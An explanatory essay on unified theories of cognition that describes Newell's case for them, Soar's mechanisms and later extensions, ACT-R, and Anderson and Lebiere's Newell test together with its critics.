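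The count in the table also leaves out variable content, which in Soar includes rules for each task. If writing the rules involved five free choices per task, each column would gain 50 adjustable elements, for a total of 110 in the separate models and 65 in the shared architecture. The ratio between them would fall from 4:1 to less than 2:1, and 80 measurements would be a weak test of either. A unified theory therefore gains most when people can learn the content, or take it from instructions, in the way the theory describes. This is probably one reason Newell, in his third remedy, called for a program that takes instructions.

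The third step assumes that behaviours share mechanisms, which the first step doesn't establish. One body both digests food and walks, yet physiologists have separate theories of digestion and walking. Newell partly answered this objection. ICCM's *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a conference retrospective 25 years after the book, quotes his remark that "it is one mind that minds them all". He accepted that the mind might have modules, but held that a theory still had to explain what each part is for and how they fit together. That is a good reason to want an account of the whole, but it doesn't guarantee that the account will consist of a few mechanisms used everywhere.

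### One example among several

Newell did not expect to cover the whole mind at once. He defined a theory loosely, as any explicit body of knowledge from which people can get answers to their questions. Baxter's *Unified theories of Cognition* (2006), a set of notes on the first chapter of Newell's book, records that he treated the list of human abilities as a list of priorities and put language off until later. By a unified theory he meant one that got "significantly further down the list" than any before it. In Rosenbloom's terms, such a theory must have more power than earlier ones but can still be far from comprehensive.

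In his *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992), which summarizes the book in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Newell explained that he had argued for unified theories entirely by presenting an example, Soar. The book applied Soar to copy typing, memory experiments, logic puzzles, sentence comprehension and a task in which children predict which way a balance beam will tip. He conceded that these accounts varied "in depth and adequacy". He presented Soar as one of several candidates, since cognitive science was not yet ready for a single theory and needed several attempts.

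Meyer and Kieras discuss two earlier candidates for a unified theory: the Model Human Processor, which Newell had built with Card and Moran, and ACT\*, a forerunner of Anderson's ACT-R. They judged that these and Soar did not model the control of the eyes, hands and voice in enough detail, so they built an architecture called EPIC that did. They used it to explain how people do two tasks at once and how pilots work in a cockpit. They also wrote that no complete and accurate unified theory existed yet.

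Unified theories can disagree just as microtheories do, and choosing between them is harder because each covers so much. Newell hoped that a rival would have to match a unified theory's whole range, so a single experiment could not overturn it.

### The grand theories of the 1930s

Before Newell, Clark Hull and other psychologists had proposed general theories of behaviour in the 1930s. Hull started from postulates about habits and drives, which he and his followers tested mostly on rats. In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, Cooper and Shallice (1995) object that Newell's approach does not adequately address the difficulties those theories ran into.

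A famous dispute of that era makes the comparison uncomfortable. Followers of Hull argued for years with those of Edward Tolman over whether rats learn the layout of a maze without a reward. In 1973 Newell put this question, known as "latent learning", on his list of 24 unresolved either/or questions. Both sides had broad theories, but that had not helped settle the matter.

The best reply is that the newer theories are programs. Theorists had to work out by hand what Hull's postulates implied. As Simon points out, a program that simulates thinking performs the task itself, so it at least shows that the proposed processes are enough to produce the behaviour. That is an advance, but many different programs can produce the same behaviour. Cooper and Shallice do not conclude that unified theories are impossible, but they ask for rigorous testing and extreme care over method, and judge that Soar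 had not met those demands despite the impressive research behind it.

### Which lines of a program are the theory?

Their other main objection is the problem of irrelevant specification. To make a theory run as a program, the programmer must settle many details about which the theorist has no opinion. Suppose a model of memory stores a list and searches it from the first item to the last. The theorist may believe that people search in this order, or the programmer may have picked the easiest way to store a list. Either way, the program will find early items faster than late ones. Unless someone has said which details are part of the theory, nobody knows whether this difference is a prediction about people.

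Newell thought one benefit of unification was that it would leave less room for arbitrary choices. A programmer modeling a single task can add an arbitrary component that happens to improve the fit, and the model is never tested on other tasks that might expose the problem. In a shared architecture, the same memory has to serve for typing, reasoning and following instructions, so an arbitrary choice that improves the fit on one task is likely to worsen it on another.

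That should catch many bad choices, but not all. Some details of a program may make no difference to any task that anyone has tried. Others may affect every task and still be only programming conveniences, and fitting them to many tasks will make them look like discoveries. Simon suggests changing one component of the program at a time and watching how its performance changes. This would identify the details that affect the predictions, but theorists would still have to decide which of those they believe. Cooper and Shallice still considered Soar "ill specified" as a psychological theory. Newell died in 1992, before he could answer them.

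### The commentaries of 1992

Newell did answer an earlier group of critics in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which printed his summary with more than twenty commentaries and his response. One commentator, the philosopher Patrick Suppes, discussed connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units resembling neurons. Newell had criticised behaviourists' stimulus-response theories as too simple, and Suppes argued in *Problem spaces, language and connectionism* (1992) that theories based purely on symbol processing, like Newell's, were also too simple. He wanted a much fuller comparison between Soar and connectionism than the few pages in the book, and thought Newell was better placed than most to write it.

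In his response Newell cited Neuro-Soar, an attempt by Rosenbloom and two colleagues to build such an architecture out of a neural network. He also cited a paper he had written with Kathleen Carley, then under review, on the nature of the social agent. Pointing to work in progress fit his view that scientists should nurture theories and change them freely. But it also makes a unified theory very hard to refute, since its supporters can blame any failure on a part they have yet to build.

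The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should try to refute their theories and give up those that fail. Newell thought this suited small hypotheses better than large theories, and turned to another philosopher, Imre Lakatos. Lakatos proposed judging a research programme, a series of theories that keep the same core while scientists revise the assumptions around it. He considered a programme healthy if its revisions led to new predictions that succeeded, and in decline if they only explained away failures.

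Lakatos's standard is reasonable, but Richard Cooper objects in *Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programmes* (2006) that Newell never showed that Soar had developed as it requires. In *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* (2007), Cooper found that Soar had followed Lakatos's principles only loosely.

### Simon's middle range

Simon, Newell's collaborator since the 1950s, agreed with much of this. He too wanted working programs in place of microtheories. But he did not share Newell's pessimism about psychology, which he said was as cumulative as any other science, and he preferred what he called "models of middle range", each covering a family of related phenomena. The General Problem Solver was one such model. Simon developed another, EPAM, with Edward Feigenbaum to explain how people memorise verbal material. ISAAC, a third, read physics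 problems from textbooks, built an internal picture of each situation and solved them.

Simon defends this strategy by arguing that nature comes in layers, and scientists can study one layer before they understand the others. Gregor Mendel worked out laws of heredity about fifty years before anyone located genes in chromosomes, and geneticists have never needed a theory of quarks. Similarly, a psychologist can compare an expert with a novice without explaining how the expert became one. Even physics, the most unified science, consists largely of separate theories of particular phenomena, which a few broad theories bind together "rather shakily".

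It matters where the divisions fall, though. Levels such as atoms and genes differ enormously in scale, so details of the lower one rarely affect the higher. But problem solving and memorising are at the same level and take place in the same few seconds. A person learning a list invents strategies, which is problem solving, and a person solving a puzzle has to remember what they have tried. If a model of each task makes its own assumptions about short-term memory, Newell's complaint of 1973 still applies. Simon's example of the memory list suggests a compromise, in which theorists keep separate models but use the same measured values in all of them.

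Simon also thought that the name "unified theories of cognition" promised too much, because nobody was trying to build a single system that represented the whole person. He saw people like Newell as trying to show that one control structure could handle every kind of thinking, so he suggested calling their work "unified theories of the control of cognition". On this reading, a unified theory resembles Rosenbloom's comprehensive architecture more than his comprehensive system, because it leaves nearly everything a person knows to other theories. Simon still admired the project, and in the preface to the third edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), which he dedicated to Newell's memory, he called Newell's last book "a powerful agenda" for understanding intelligent systems.

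## How does Soar try to cover all of cognition with a few mechanisms?

Soar's designers set out to use as few mechanisms as possible. In *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (1991), Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues argued that nearly all of an architecture's basic mechanisms should be at work in every intelligent act. When they wanted Soar to do something new, they considered adding a mechanism only if they found no good way to do it with the existing ones. Around 1990 Soar therefore had one kind of long-term memory, one procedure for making decisions, one source of goals and one way of learning.

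### Problem spaces

Soar handles every task as movement through a problem space. A problem space consists of states, which describe possible situations, and operators, which turn one state into another. In the Eight Puzzle, eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one empty square. Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and the only operator slides a tile into the empty square. To solve the puzzle, a person or program applies the operator repeatedly until the tiles are in the right order. The problem space doesn't need a rule against lifting tiles out of the frame because it has no operator for that.

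Lehman and colleagues model a rookie baseball pitcher called Joe, who also works in a problem space. His starting state includes the batter's name and batting hand, the weather, and the count of balls and strikes. His operators are the pitches he can throw, and his goal is any state in which the batter is out. While he works in this problem space, he does not consider unrelated actions such as doing his laundry. Newell proposed that all deliberate, goal-directed thinking takes this form.

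### One memory and one decision cycle

Soar's working memory holds the current situation, which consists of the goal, the problem space, the state and the selected operator. Soar stores everything else, including facts, as production rules in a single long-term memory. For example, a rule can pair the condition "someone asks what colour the cat Fred is" with the action of putting "green" into working memory.

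In earlier production systems, each rule was a possible action, so the program had to choose one rule to carry out at a time. Soar's rules only retrieve knowledge. All the rules that match can therefore fire at once, and a separate procedure makes the choice. The two phases together form the decision cycle:

1. **Elaboration.** Every rule whose conditions match working memory fires. The results may satisfy the conditions of further rules, which then fire too. This continues until no more rules match.
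2. **Decision.** A fixed procedure looks at the suggestions that the rules have made and changes one thing in the goal's description, usually by selecting an operator.

The rules express their suggestions using a small set of preferences. A rule can mark an operator as acceptable, better or worse than another, the best available, or one to reject. The decision procedure works on these preferences and contains no knowledge of baseball.

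When the batter Sam Pro steps up to the plate, one rule adds to the state that he is left-handed. This triggers a second wave of rules that propose the fast ball and the curve ball. In a third wave, a rule adds a preference for the curve ball. No more rules match, so the decision procedure selects the curve ball, and in the next cycle another rule sends the command to throw it. Because Soar decides only after the rules have stopped firing, it takes into account everything in long-term memory that the situation brings up. However, Soar can select only one operator per cycle, which creates a bottleneck.

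### When knowledge runs out

If the modeller leaves out the rule that favours the curve ball, the other rules propose both pitches and nothing separates them. Soar then reaches an impasse, where its decision procedure cannot make a choice. Besides ties like this one, impasses arise when preferences contradict one another, when no rule proposes anything, and when Soar has selected an operator but has no rules for carrying it out.

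At an impasse, Soar automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it, with its own problem space, state and operators. If Soar gets stuck there too, it creates another subgoal below the first. Soar plans and reflects on its own decisions inside subgoals, so it has no separate module for either. If an answer turns up higher in the stack, perhaps because the catcher signals for a particular pitch, Soar drops the subgoals it no longer needs.

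In the baseball model, Joe tries to break the tie by remembering how each pitch has worked before. The subgoal starts with only the two tied pitches in its state. An operator copies features of the current situation into the state, one at a time and in random order. When the state contains both the batter's left-handedness and the windy weather, they trigger a memory of an earlier game in which a fast ball to a left-hander on a windy day led to a home run. Another operator evaluates the memory and adds a preference for the curve ball. This breaks the tie, the subgoal disappears, and Joe throws the curve ball.

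### Chunking

Soar then learns from what has just happened. The architecture traces back through the rules that fired in the subgoal to find which parts of the original situation the result depended on. It makes these the conditions of a new rule, called a chunk, and makes the result its action. In plain English, the chunk from the baseball example is:

*If you are choosing a pitch, and both the curve ball and the fast ball are under consideration, and the batter is left-handed, and it is windy, then prefer the curve ball.*

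The state also contained Sam Pro's name and the count, but neither was used to recall the home run, so neither appears in the chunk, which will apply to any left-handed batter on any windy day. The next time Joe faces that situation, the chunk fires during elaboration, the impasse does not arise, and he chooses the curve ball without having to recall the home run.

Lehman and colleagues call chunking deductive because it adds nothing that the model could not already have worked out from its rules and memories. But the reasoning inside the subgoal can be a poor guess. Joe's model concluded from a single home run that curve balls are better for all left-handers in the wind, and the chunk made this guess permanent. Soar never deletes a rule, so to correct a bad chunk it has to detect the mistake, go back through the same kind of subgoal, and learn further rules that override the first one.

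Rosenbloom and colleagues showed what chunking can do on a larger task by teaching Soar to subtract. They gave it nine simple operators, such as writing an answer in a column, moving one column to the left, and adding ten to a digit. They did not give it the procedure that children learn at school. On the problem 22 − 3, all nine operators were therefore acceptable at every step, and Soar reached one tie after another. It broke the ties by trying operators out in subgoals, with advice from the researchers about which to try first. One of the chunks it learned was, in effect:

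*If you want to write the difference in a column, and the bottom digit is greater than the top digit, then borrow into that column.*

This chunk does not mention 2 or 3, because the reasoning in the subgoal did not depend on those digits. After learning one or two such rules for each operator, Soar could solve every multi-column subtraction problem with a positive answer. But its only test of success was whether each column had an answer, so without the advice it could have learned a wrong procedure just as easily.

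### One core, many search methods

AI researchers call a problem-solving method weak if it needs very little knowledge of the task. Weak methods work on almost anything, though often slowly. One is depth-first search, which follows a line of possibilities to its end before backing up to try another. Another is hill climbing, which always takes the step that brings the biggest immediate improvement. Programmers usually wrote each method as a separate procedure, so a person or program had to choose among them.

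In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell (1983) proposed a single way of organising knowledge that would produce the behaviour of all the weak methods. Its core is a cycle in which the system proposes operators and, when they tie, tries them out in a subgoal. The system combines this cycle with a few rules about the task, and the method that emerges depends on those rules.

For example, a robot looking for the kitchen in an unfamiliar building might come to three doors. If its rules cover only how to go through doors and how to recognise a kitchen, it reaches a tie among the doors. It then does a depth-first search in a subgoal. It imagines going through the first door, finds more doors there, reaches another tie, and continues until it arrives at the kitchen or a dead end.

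Two more rules can guide the robot's choice. One calculates each room's straight-line distance from the kitchen, and the other prefers the shorter distance. If the rooms behind the three doors are 12, 7 and 9 metres from the kitchen, the robot looks one step ahead and takes the second door. This is hill climbing, and it has the usual weakness that the robot can get stuck, since the room 7 metres away may have no other exit. If the robot also has rules for the correct route, no tie arises and it doesn't search.

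Hill climbing emerges in Soar from small pieces of knowledge, rather than being chosen from a list of methods. Rosenbloom and colleagues call these pieces "method increments" and report that versions of Soar had shown more than 30 search methods, as well as mixtures of them. With rules for scoring positions and combining the scores, even the look-ahead methods of game-playing programs emerge in the same way.

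This is the best evidence that a few mechanisms can do the work of many, at least for problem solving. However, the core of Soar in this period also included 55 default rules for dealing with impasses, 33 of which set up the look-ahead search that resolves ties. Rosenbloom and colleagues thought that some of these rules must be innate, and so arguably part of the architecture, but could not yet tell how many. The claim that Soar had only a handful of mechanisms therefore depends on counting the default rules as knowledge rather than architecture.

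### From ten milliseconds to ten seconds

Newell tied this machinery to human thought through time. He divided mental activity into levels, each about ten times slower than the one below because it combines several steps of the lower level. Rosenbloom and colleagues give four levels for cognition:

| Approximate time in people | What happens | In Soar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | Access to a piece of memory | Rules match and fire |
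| 100 milliseconds | One elementary deliberate choice | One decision |
| 1 second | A simple operation made up of several choices | A short sequence of decisions |
| 10 seconds | Attainment of a goal | A longer sequence of decisions |

Faster processes belong to the nervous system. At slower levels, people's goals and knowledge are usually enough to predict what they will do.

At these speeds, someone who answers a question in one second has time for about ten elementary choices, with about ten successive memory accesses for each. So a theory in which people examine a thousand possibilities one after another before answering must be wrong. Soar makes its choices one at a time, but its rules fire in parallel, so a great deal of knowledge can bear on a single choice.

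Newell's book uses times like these to explain stimulus-response compatibility, the finding that people respond faster when the layout of the controls matches the layout of the signals. Suppose a person presses the left button for the left light and the right button for the right light. If an experimenter reverses the pairing, the person has to turn "left" into "right" before responding. This extra elementary choice should add about 100 milliseconds, but in experiments with two lights and two buttons the delay is usually somewhat shorter.

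Copy typing is a harder case. A typist working at 60 words a minute, with five characters a word, strikes a key every 200 milliseconds. That leaves time for only about two elementary choices per key, and people need longer than 200 milliseconds to see a single letter and press its key. Typists must therefore read later letters while still typing earlier ones. Soar allows for this because its perception and movement run in parallel with its decisions.

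Such estimates are accurate to within a factor of a few. They would rule out a theory in which crossing the buttons added two seconds, but they could not distinguish a model that needs one extra choice from a model that needs two. Testing Soar against people also requires counting its decisions instead of timing the program. In 1991 Soar happened to make about ten decisions a second on an ordinary workstation, close to the human figure, but by 2022 it could run hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person.

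### Practice, language and attention

The power law of practice, which describes how people speed up at a task, usually takes the form

*T* = *B* × *N*^(−*a*)

where *T* is the time that the task takes on attempt *N*, *B* is the time on the first attempt, and *a* sets how quickly people improve. If each doubling of practice cuts the time by a fifth, then 2^(−*a*) = 0.8, which gives an *a* of about 0.32. Someone who needs 10 seconds on the first attempt will need about 4.8 seconds on the tenth, 2.3 on the hundredth and 1.1 on the thousandth. The first nine repetitions save more than five seconds, while the 900 between the hundredth and the thousandth save little more than one.

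A single chunk improves performance in one jump rather than along a smooth curve. Once Joe's model has its rule about windy days, for example, the impasse disappears completely. The smooth curve appears only in tasks with many different combinations, which the learner meets at different times and turns into chunks one by one.

The power law is also weaker evidence for Soar than it looks, because chunking was first proposed to explain it, and a theory gains little support from fitting the data that inspired it. Later results, such as the use of chunking to learn subtraction, are stronger evidence because chunking wasn't designed for them.

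Soar also fits data that played no part in its design, and Lehman and colleagues list three examples. NL-Soar, a model of how people understand and produce language, explains why readers stumble over sentences like "Without her contributions failed to come in". SCA, which learns categories, matches people's response times, accuracy and learning rate. NOVA, a model of visual attention, matches reaction times from several experiments.

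These models constrained one another when researchers combined them. NTD-Soar simulated the NASA official who directs the tests before a space shuttle launch and has to watch screens, listen to colleagues and make decisions all at once. Its builders took the language component from NL-Soar and the attention component from NOVA. Since sounds fade quickly in NL-Soar, the simulated director could not put off listening until a convenient moment. NL-Soar had been built to model language alone, so its makers had to restructure it to work alongside other activities. Newell had hoped that unification would make theories constrain one another in this way.

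### What Soar lacked in 1990

In his book, Newell listed constraints that shape the mind and judged whether Soar met them. He answered yes for adaptive behaviour, real-time operation and learning, among others, but no for language, living in a social community and having a sense of self.

The 1991 analysis, which Newell wrote with Rosenbloom, Laird and Robert McCarl, describes further limits of Soar. Programmers still chose its top-level task, although a general intelligence would need motives for choosing tasks on its own. Soar was not yet good at drawing general rules from a set of examples, and nobody had tried to make it build a model of its surroundings by experiment. The team had connected Soar to a camera and a robot arm that moved blocks, but ordinary software outside Soar handled the difficult parts of vision, and the team avoided problems such as working out an object's shape.

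They were also unsure about memory. Because every item was a production rule, and chunking was the only way to make new rules, Soar could not store a fact directly. It had to use the fact while solving a problem in a subgoal, so that chunking could capture the result. In practice, this meant relating the new fact to something already in memory. Rosenbloom and colleagues argued that if people have to understand something to learn it, then Soar's indirect method is natural and a plain "store" command is not. That is plausible for a school lesson, but much less so for a telephone number, which people can memorise without understanding it.

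### New memories and new kinds of learning

Over the following decades Laird and his colleagues added several mechanisms, which he described in his 2012 book *The Soar Cognitive Architecture* and again in his *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*. Soar still has production rules, a decision cycle, impasses and chunking, but it now has three long-term memories instead of one, and chunking is no longer its only way to learn.

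| | Around 1990 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Production rules | Production rules, semantic memory, episodic memory |
| Learning | Chunking | Chunking, reinforcement learning, automatic storage of episodes |
| Form of knowledge | Symbols | Symbols, plus images and three-dimensional scenes |
| Preferences between operators | Symbolic | Symbolic and numeric |
| Source of subgoals | Impasses | Impasses |

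Semantic memory holds general facts, such as the layout of a building or the meanings of words. To retrieve a fact, a rule puts a partial description into working memory, such as "a room with a trash can in it", and Soar finds the best match. Soar favors items it has used often or recently and items connected with what is already in working memory. After a mention of a river, for example, the word "bank" is more likely to retrieve the side of a river than a place that keeps money. According to Laird, one practical reason to store facts separately is that rules take longer to match as working memory grows, so Soar cannot keep everything there.

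Episodic memory holds Soar's past experiences. At the end of every decision, Soar automatically stores a snapshot of its situation, recording only what has changed since the last one. In the 1996 baseball model, Lehman and colleagues had to write Joe's memory of the home run by hand, as a production rule. With episodic memory, Soar would have stored the game as it happened. Joe could then have retrieved a snapshot of it with the description "left-handed batter, windy day" and stepped through the following snapshots to see how the game went.

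Reinforcement learning adjusts behaviour according to rewards. In Soar, it works on rules that give an operator a number, which stands for the total reward that Soar can expect after choosing it. After each result, Soar moves the number a little towards what happened:

new value = old value + *α* × (reward + expected later reward − old value)

Here the learning rate *α* sets the size of the step. (This version ignores a discount that makes distant rewards count for less.) Suppose that Joe's fast ball to left-handers has a value of 0.4 and *α* is 0.1. The batter hits a home run, which counts as a reward of −1, and there is no later reward to expect. The value falls to 0.4 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.4) = 0.26. The fast ball is now a little less attractive, but its value may recover if later pitches go well. Chunking, by contrast, turned one home run into a fixed preference. Soar's designers switch chunking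 off wherever a decision depended on these numbers, because a chunk would encode a matter of chance as certain.

The last major addition is a spatial-visual system, which lets Soar work with pictures and scenes. A Soar program can rotate an imagined object, move it, and check whether it would hit something, instead of reasoning about a list of symbols that describe it. One of Laird's examples uses most of the architecture. A person is asked to imagine the word WOW, turn it upside down, and say when they last saw the sister of the person it now names. In Soar, rules and semantic memory interpret the instructions. The spatial-visual system produces the image and rotates it, and perceptual memory recognises the result as MOM. Semantic memory identifies her sister, an aunt, and episodic memory retrieves the last meeting with the aunt.

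The new mechanisms have also allowed Soar to fit more human data. In the Remote Associates Test, people see three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them, in this case "cheese". Jule Schatz, Steven Jones and Laird built a Soar model that searches a large store of word associations in semantic memory, which the 1990 version of Soar didn't have. The model's best version accounts for 98% of the variation in how difficult the problems are for people.

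Since then, development has mostly refined the existing system. The 2024 release notes for Soar 9.6.3 list better programming tools and a changed default for chunking, but no new kind of memory or learning. Research is moving faster than the software. The project's *Publications* list includes a 2025 article by James Boggs on integrating visual and symbolic processing, and work by several groups on combining Soar with large language models.

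### Was the original set sufficient?

Whether Soar's original mechanisms were sufficient depends on the standard used. If some set of rules only had to make Soar do a task, the 1990 version was sufficient, because its architecture can carry out any computation. But any ordinary computer with enough memory can do the same, and Rosenbloom and colleagues acknowledged that this ability did not explain why Soar was a better basis for intelligence than any other general-purpose system.

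They also had a stricter standard, by which a task is natural for an architecture if the architecture can do it without an extra layer of software to interpret it. Joe's model could recall the home run in 1996, but only because somebody had written the memory as a rule. By this standard, Soar's original mechanisms fell short. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the current Soar manual, Soar's developers acknowledge that they found these mechanisms "insufficient" once they applied Soar to varied tasks in complex environments, though they still want to keep the number of mechanisms small.

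The additions most weaken a claim that Lehman and colleagues made in 1996. They assumed that chunking was the basis of all types of human learning because it was the only mechanism that changed Soar's long-term memory. Soar now has other ways to learn, so that argument no longer works. The problem spaces, impasses and universal weak method have lasted much better, but the same group keeping them for forty years doesn't show that a mind needs them.

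Adding semantic memory to Soar was progress in one respect, because it led to a successful account of a test that the older Soar could not have modelled in the same way. But the freedom to add a mechanism for each gap makes Soar hard to refute, as Newell's appeals to unfinished work already did. Soar's developers promise on its website an architecture with all the primitive capabilities behind human cognition. This promise is hard to check because the list of those capabilities has already grown several times.

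In 2022, Laird rated Soar on fifteen capabilities. He gave it a "yes" on eight, a "partial" on five and a "no" on two, which were a sense of self and a basic stock of common sense. He cautioned that most of the ratings rested on showing that a capability existed in some Soar program, which does not prove that it works across all the tasks a general intelligence would face. He wrote that a harsher judge might give many of the items no more than a "partial". After forty years of work on Soar, he still felt that essential elements were missing.

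He most missed the ability to start with the architecture and a little innate knowledge and grow into a capable agent. The closest attempt is Rosie, a Soar program that learns new tasks from instructions in restricted English. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe and sudoku, as well as errands for a mobile robot. But it makes little progress without close human guidance, and it cannot form new abstract concepts by itself.

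Laird does not know whether the missing common sense is a matter of knowledge or of mechanisms. Giving Soar a large body of innate knowledge may be enough, in which case the architecture could already be comprehensive even though every program written in it falls short. But if Soar's memories cannot represent such knowledge, or its learning mechanisms cannot acquire it, the architecture is incomplete.

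## How can one tell whether a theory covers the whole mind?

Laird's list of fifteen capabilities is one of a series of checklists that began with Newell's. In 1980, and again in his 1990 book, Newell listed thirteen requirements for the architecture of the human mind, spending less than two pages on them each time. John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who have worked together on ACT-R since 1990, explained the requirements at length in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition* (2004) and proposed judging any theory of the whole mind by them.

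Most of the requirements are functional, meaning they concern what a mind must be able to do, not how closely a theory fits a particular experiment. Newell complained that theorists of short-term memory neglected such requirements. Their models predicted which items on a list people would forget, but nobody had shown that a person with such a limited memory could function intelligently. Anderson and Lebiere agreed that a theory is wrong if it correctly predicts what people forget but implies that readers cannot follow a story.

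They reduced the list to twelve criteria and proposed a test for each:

1. Flexible behaviour: can the architecture carry out any computation, while failing now and then as people do?
2. Real-time performance: can it respond as fast as people?
3. Adaptive behaviour: does what it does serve a useful purpose in the real world?
4. Vast knowledge: how does its performance change as its store of knowledge grows?
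5. Dynamic behaviour: can it cope with a world that changes unexpectedly?
6. Knowledge integration: can it combine what it knows into inferences, analogies and metaphors?
7. Natural language: could it take a test of reading comprehension?
8. Consciousness: can it produce phenomena such as subliminal perception, and explain what they are good for?
9. Learning: does it account for the main kinds of human learning, from memorising facts to conditioning?
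10. Development: can it explain how children's abilities unfold?
11. Evolution: does it say anything about how the human mind arose and how it differs from those of other animals?
12. Brain: do its components correspond to brain structures?

The last three criteria constrain how a mind can come about and what it can consist of, while the others are abilities. Newell's version of the sixth criterion required the use of symbols. Anderson and Lebiere thought he had confused a mechanism with the ability it supports, which would have ruled out any theory without symbols from the start. They kept the ability as the criterion and dropped the requirement for symbols.

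### ACT-R

ACT-R, the other large attempt at a unified theory besides Soar, goes back to a theory Anderson published in 1976. It divides the mind into modules that work in parallel. In the 2003 version, separate modules handle vision, hearing, the hands and speech. Another holds the current goal, and declarative memory stores facts. Each module has a buffer, a small store for what it is currently processing, and production rules respond only to what is in the buffers.

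Suppose someone reads "3 + 4" on a screen and types the answer. The vision module puts the problem in its buffer. A rule matches the problem and requests the sum from declarative memory. Once the fact that 3 + 4 = 7 arrives in the memory buffer, another rule makes the hand module press the 7 key.

Unlike Soar, ACT-R fires only one rule at a time, even when many match. It chooses the rule with the highest utility, an estimate from past experience of how likely the rule is to reach the goal and how long that will take. Random noise sometimes makes it choose a different rule, so models make occasional mistakes and keep trying other strategies. The one-rule limit is also a claim about people, and it implies that nobody can do mental addition and multiplication together as fast as either one alone.

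ACT-R also gives each stored fact an activation, a number that determines how quickly and reliably a model can recall it. Its main component is the base-level activation *B*, which reflects how often and how recently the fact has come up:

*B* = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^(−*d*))

Here *t*ⱼ is the time in seconds since the *j*th encounter with the fact, and the sum is over all encounters. The decay rate *d* is usually 0.5, so each encounter contributes one divided by the square root of its age.

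Suppose someone encountered a fact 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. In ACT-R, the recent encounter contributes 1/√10, or 0.316, and the older one 1/√100, or 0.100. The fact's activation, *B*, is the natural logarithm of the sum, so *B* = ln(0.416) = −0.88. If nothing reminds the person of the fact for another 90 seconds, the encounters are 100 and 190 seconds old and contribute 0.100 and 0.073, so the activation falls to −1.76. Recall time is proportional to *e*^(−*B*) if nothing else affects activation, so recalling the fact now takes about 2.4 times as long.

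Anderson justified this equation by studying the environment. The longer people have gone without needing a piece of information, the less likely they are to need it now, so a good memory should make it correspondingly harder to retrieve. On this account, forgetting serves a purpose, which answers Newell's complaint about theories of short-term memory.

### The price of accuracy

Equations like this one give ACT-R high fidelity. Every step in a model takes a specified time, so every model predicts how long a task will take. Anderson and Lebiere reported that undergraduates in their classes were building models that predicted people's response times without adjusting any parameters.

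The same commitments make it harder to extend ACT-R to more abilities. Because a modeller cannot speed up rules or recall to suit the task, Anderson and Lebiere were unsure whether ACT-R could process language as fast as people do. A theory with looser timing would avoid this problem but predict less. The base-level equation describes how available a fact is, but not how someone recognises a face or why they care about a goal. In 2003 ACT-R had no adequate mechanisms for object recognition, mental imagery, emotion or motivation.

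No one had built an ACT-R model with nearly as much knowledge as a person has, either. One project had loaded in WordNet, a dictionary-like database, which came to more than 400,000 items, but no one had analysed the results in depth. The problem persisted, and Ororbia and Kelly (2021) wrote in *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* that architectures such as ACT-R cope poorly with images and with collections of hundreds of millions of words.

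Anderson and Lebiere's best example of breadth was programs built on Soar that played the pilots in an Air Force simulation with 5,000 participants, some of them human. This shows that an architecture can cope with unpredictable events, but it tests a theory much less strictly than predicting response times in a laboratory does.

ACT-R can sometimes do both, as a model of the English past tense shows. Children often get a verb such as "break" right at first, then say "breaked" for a while, and later return to "broke". Niels Taatgen and Anderson's model could at first either recall a verb's past tense or recall another verb's and copy the pattern. Repeated copying produced a general rule for adding "-ed". As the rule proved useful, its utility rose, and the model began to apply it to irregular verbs too. Meanwhile, hearing irregular forms raised their activation until the model went back to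 recalling them.

The model received no corrections, and it received words about as often as children hear them. It also explained why irregular verbs tend to be common, because a rare irregular form never gains enough activation to persist.

### The grades

Anderson and Lebiere graded two theories, their own and classical connectionism, the older style of neural network from which large language models descend. They first planned to give ACT-R letter grades, but decided that they could not fairly mark their own theory against a competitor. Instead they ranked each theory's performance on the twelve criteria against its performance on the others:

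| Grade | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Brain | Real time |
| Better | Adaptive behaviour, language, learning, development | Flexible, adaptive and dynamic behaviour, learning |
| Mixed | Flexible and dynamic behaviour | Vast knowledge, knowledge integration |
| Worse | Real time, vast knowledge, knowledge integration, consciousness | Language, consciousness, development, brain |
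| Worst | Evolution | Evolution |

Anderson and Lebiere rated connectionism "better" on language, but they still thought networks were "hardly ready to take the SAT", the American college admission test, which large language models now do well on. Networks were weak on vast knowledge because of catastrophic interference, in which learning something new overwrites what a network learned before.

Every theory gets the same number of good and bad grades under this scheme, so a theory that met all twelve criteria perfectly would still have a "worst", and one that failed them all would have a "best". The Newell test can therefore show theorists where to work next, but not whether a theory covers the whole mind. Anderson and Lebiere intended this because they thought it too early to call any theory a success or a failure. They recalled Simon's view that the useful thing to learn about a theory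 was "how it is wrong and how it can be improved".

### What the critics said

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with replies from other researchers, as it had in 1992 with Newell's summary of his book. Several of these researchers questioned the list itself. The cognitive scientist Petros Gelepithis objected that it left out emotion, creativity and culture, and pointed out that Newell's 1990 list had included living in a social community. The philosopher David Spurrett wanted a criterion for having a body. Tetris players often rotate a falling piece on the screen to see whether it fits, because this is faster and more reliable than rotating it in their heads. A theory that covered only processes inside the head would miss this kind of thinking.

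Anderson and Lebiere agreed that emotion and social behaviour deserved a place on Newell's lists. They said a larger omission was how accurately a theory predicts experimental results. Newell had left this out only because his lists were about function, and they suggested giving it half the weight in any final test.

Taatgen, whose own model the article praised, objected that the test rewards a theory for what it can do but rarely penalises it for doing too much. An architecture that can carry out any computation can also produce behaviour that no human has ever shown. He wanted each criterion to include a limit, so that a theory of language, for example, should also rule out languages that could not exist. ACT-R rules out one such case, a language in which common words are regular and rare ones irregular.

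Prasad Tadepalli, a computer scientist, doubted that one could test an architecture at all. He compared architectures to programming languages, in which people can write both good and bad theories. ACT-R's past-tense model explains why irregular verbs are common, but any system that learns from noisy examples needs more examples to learn an exception, so the explanation may depend little on ACT-R.

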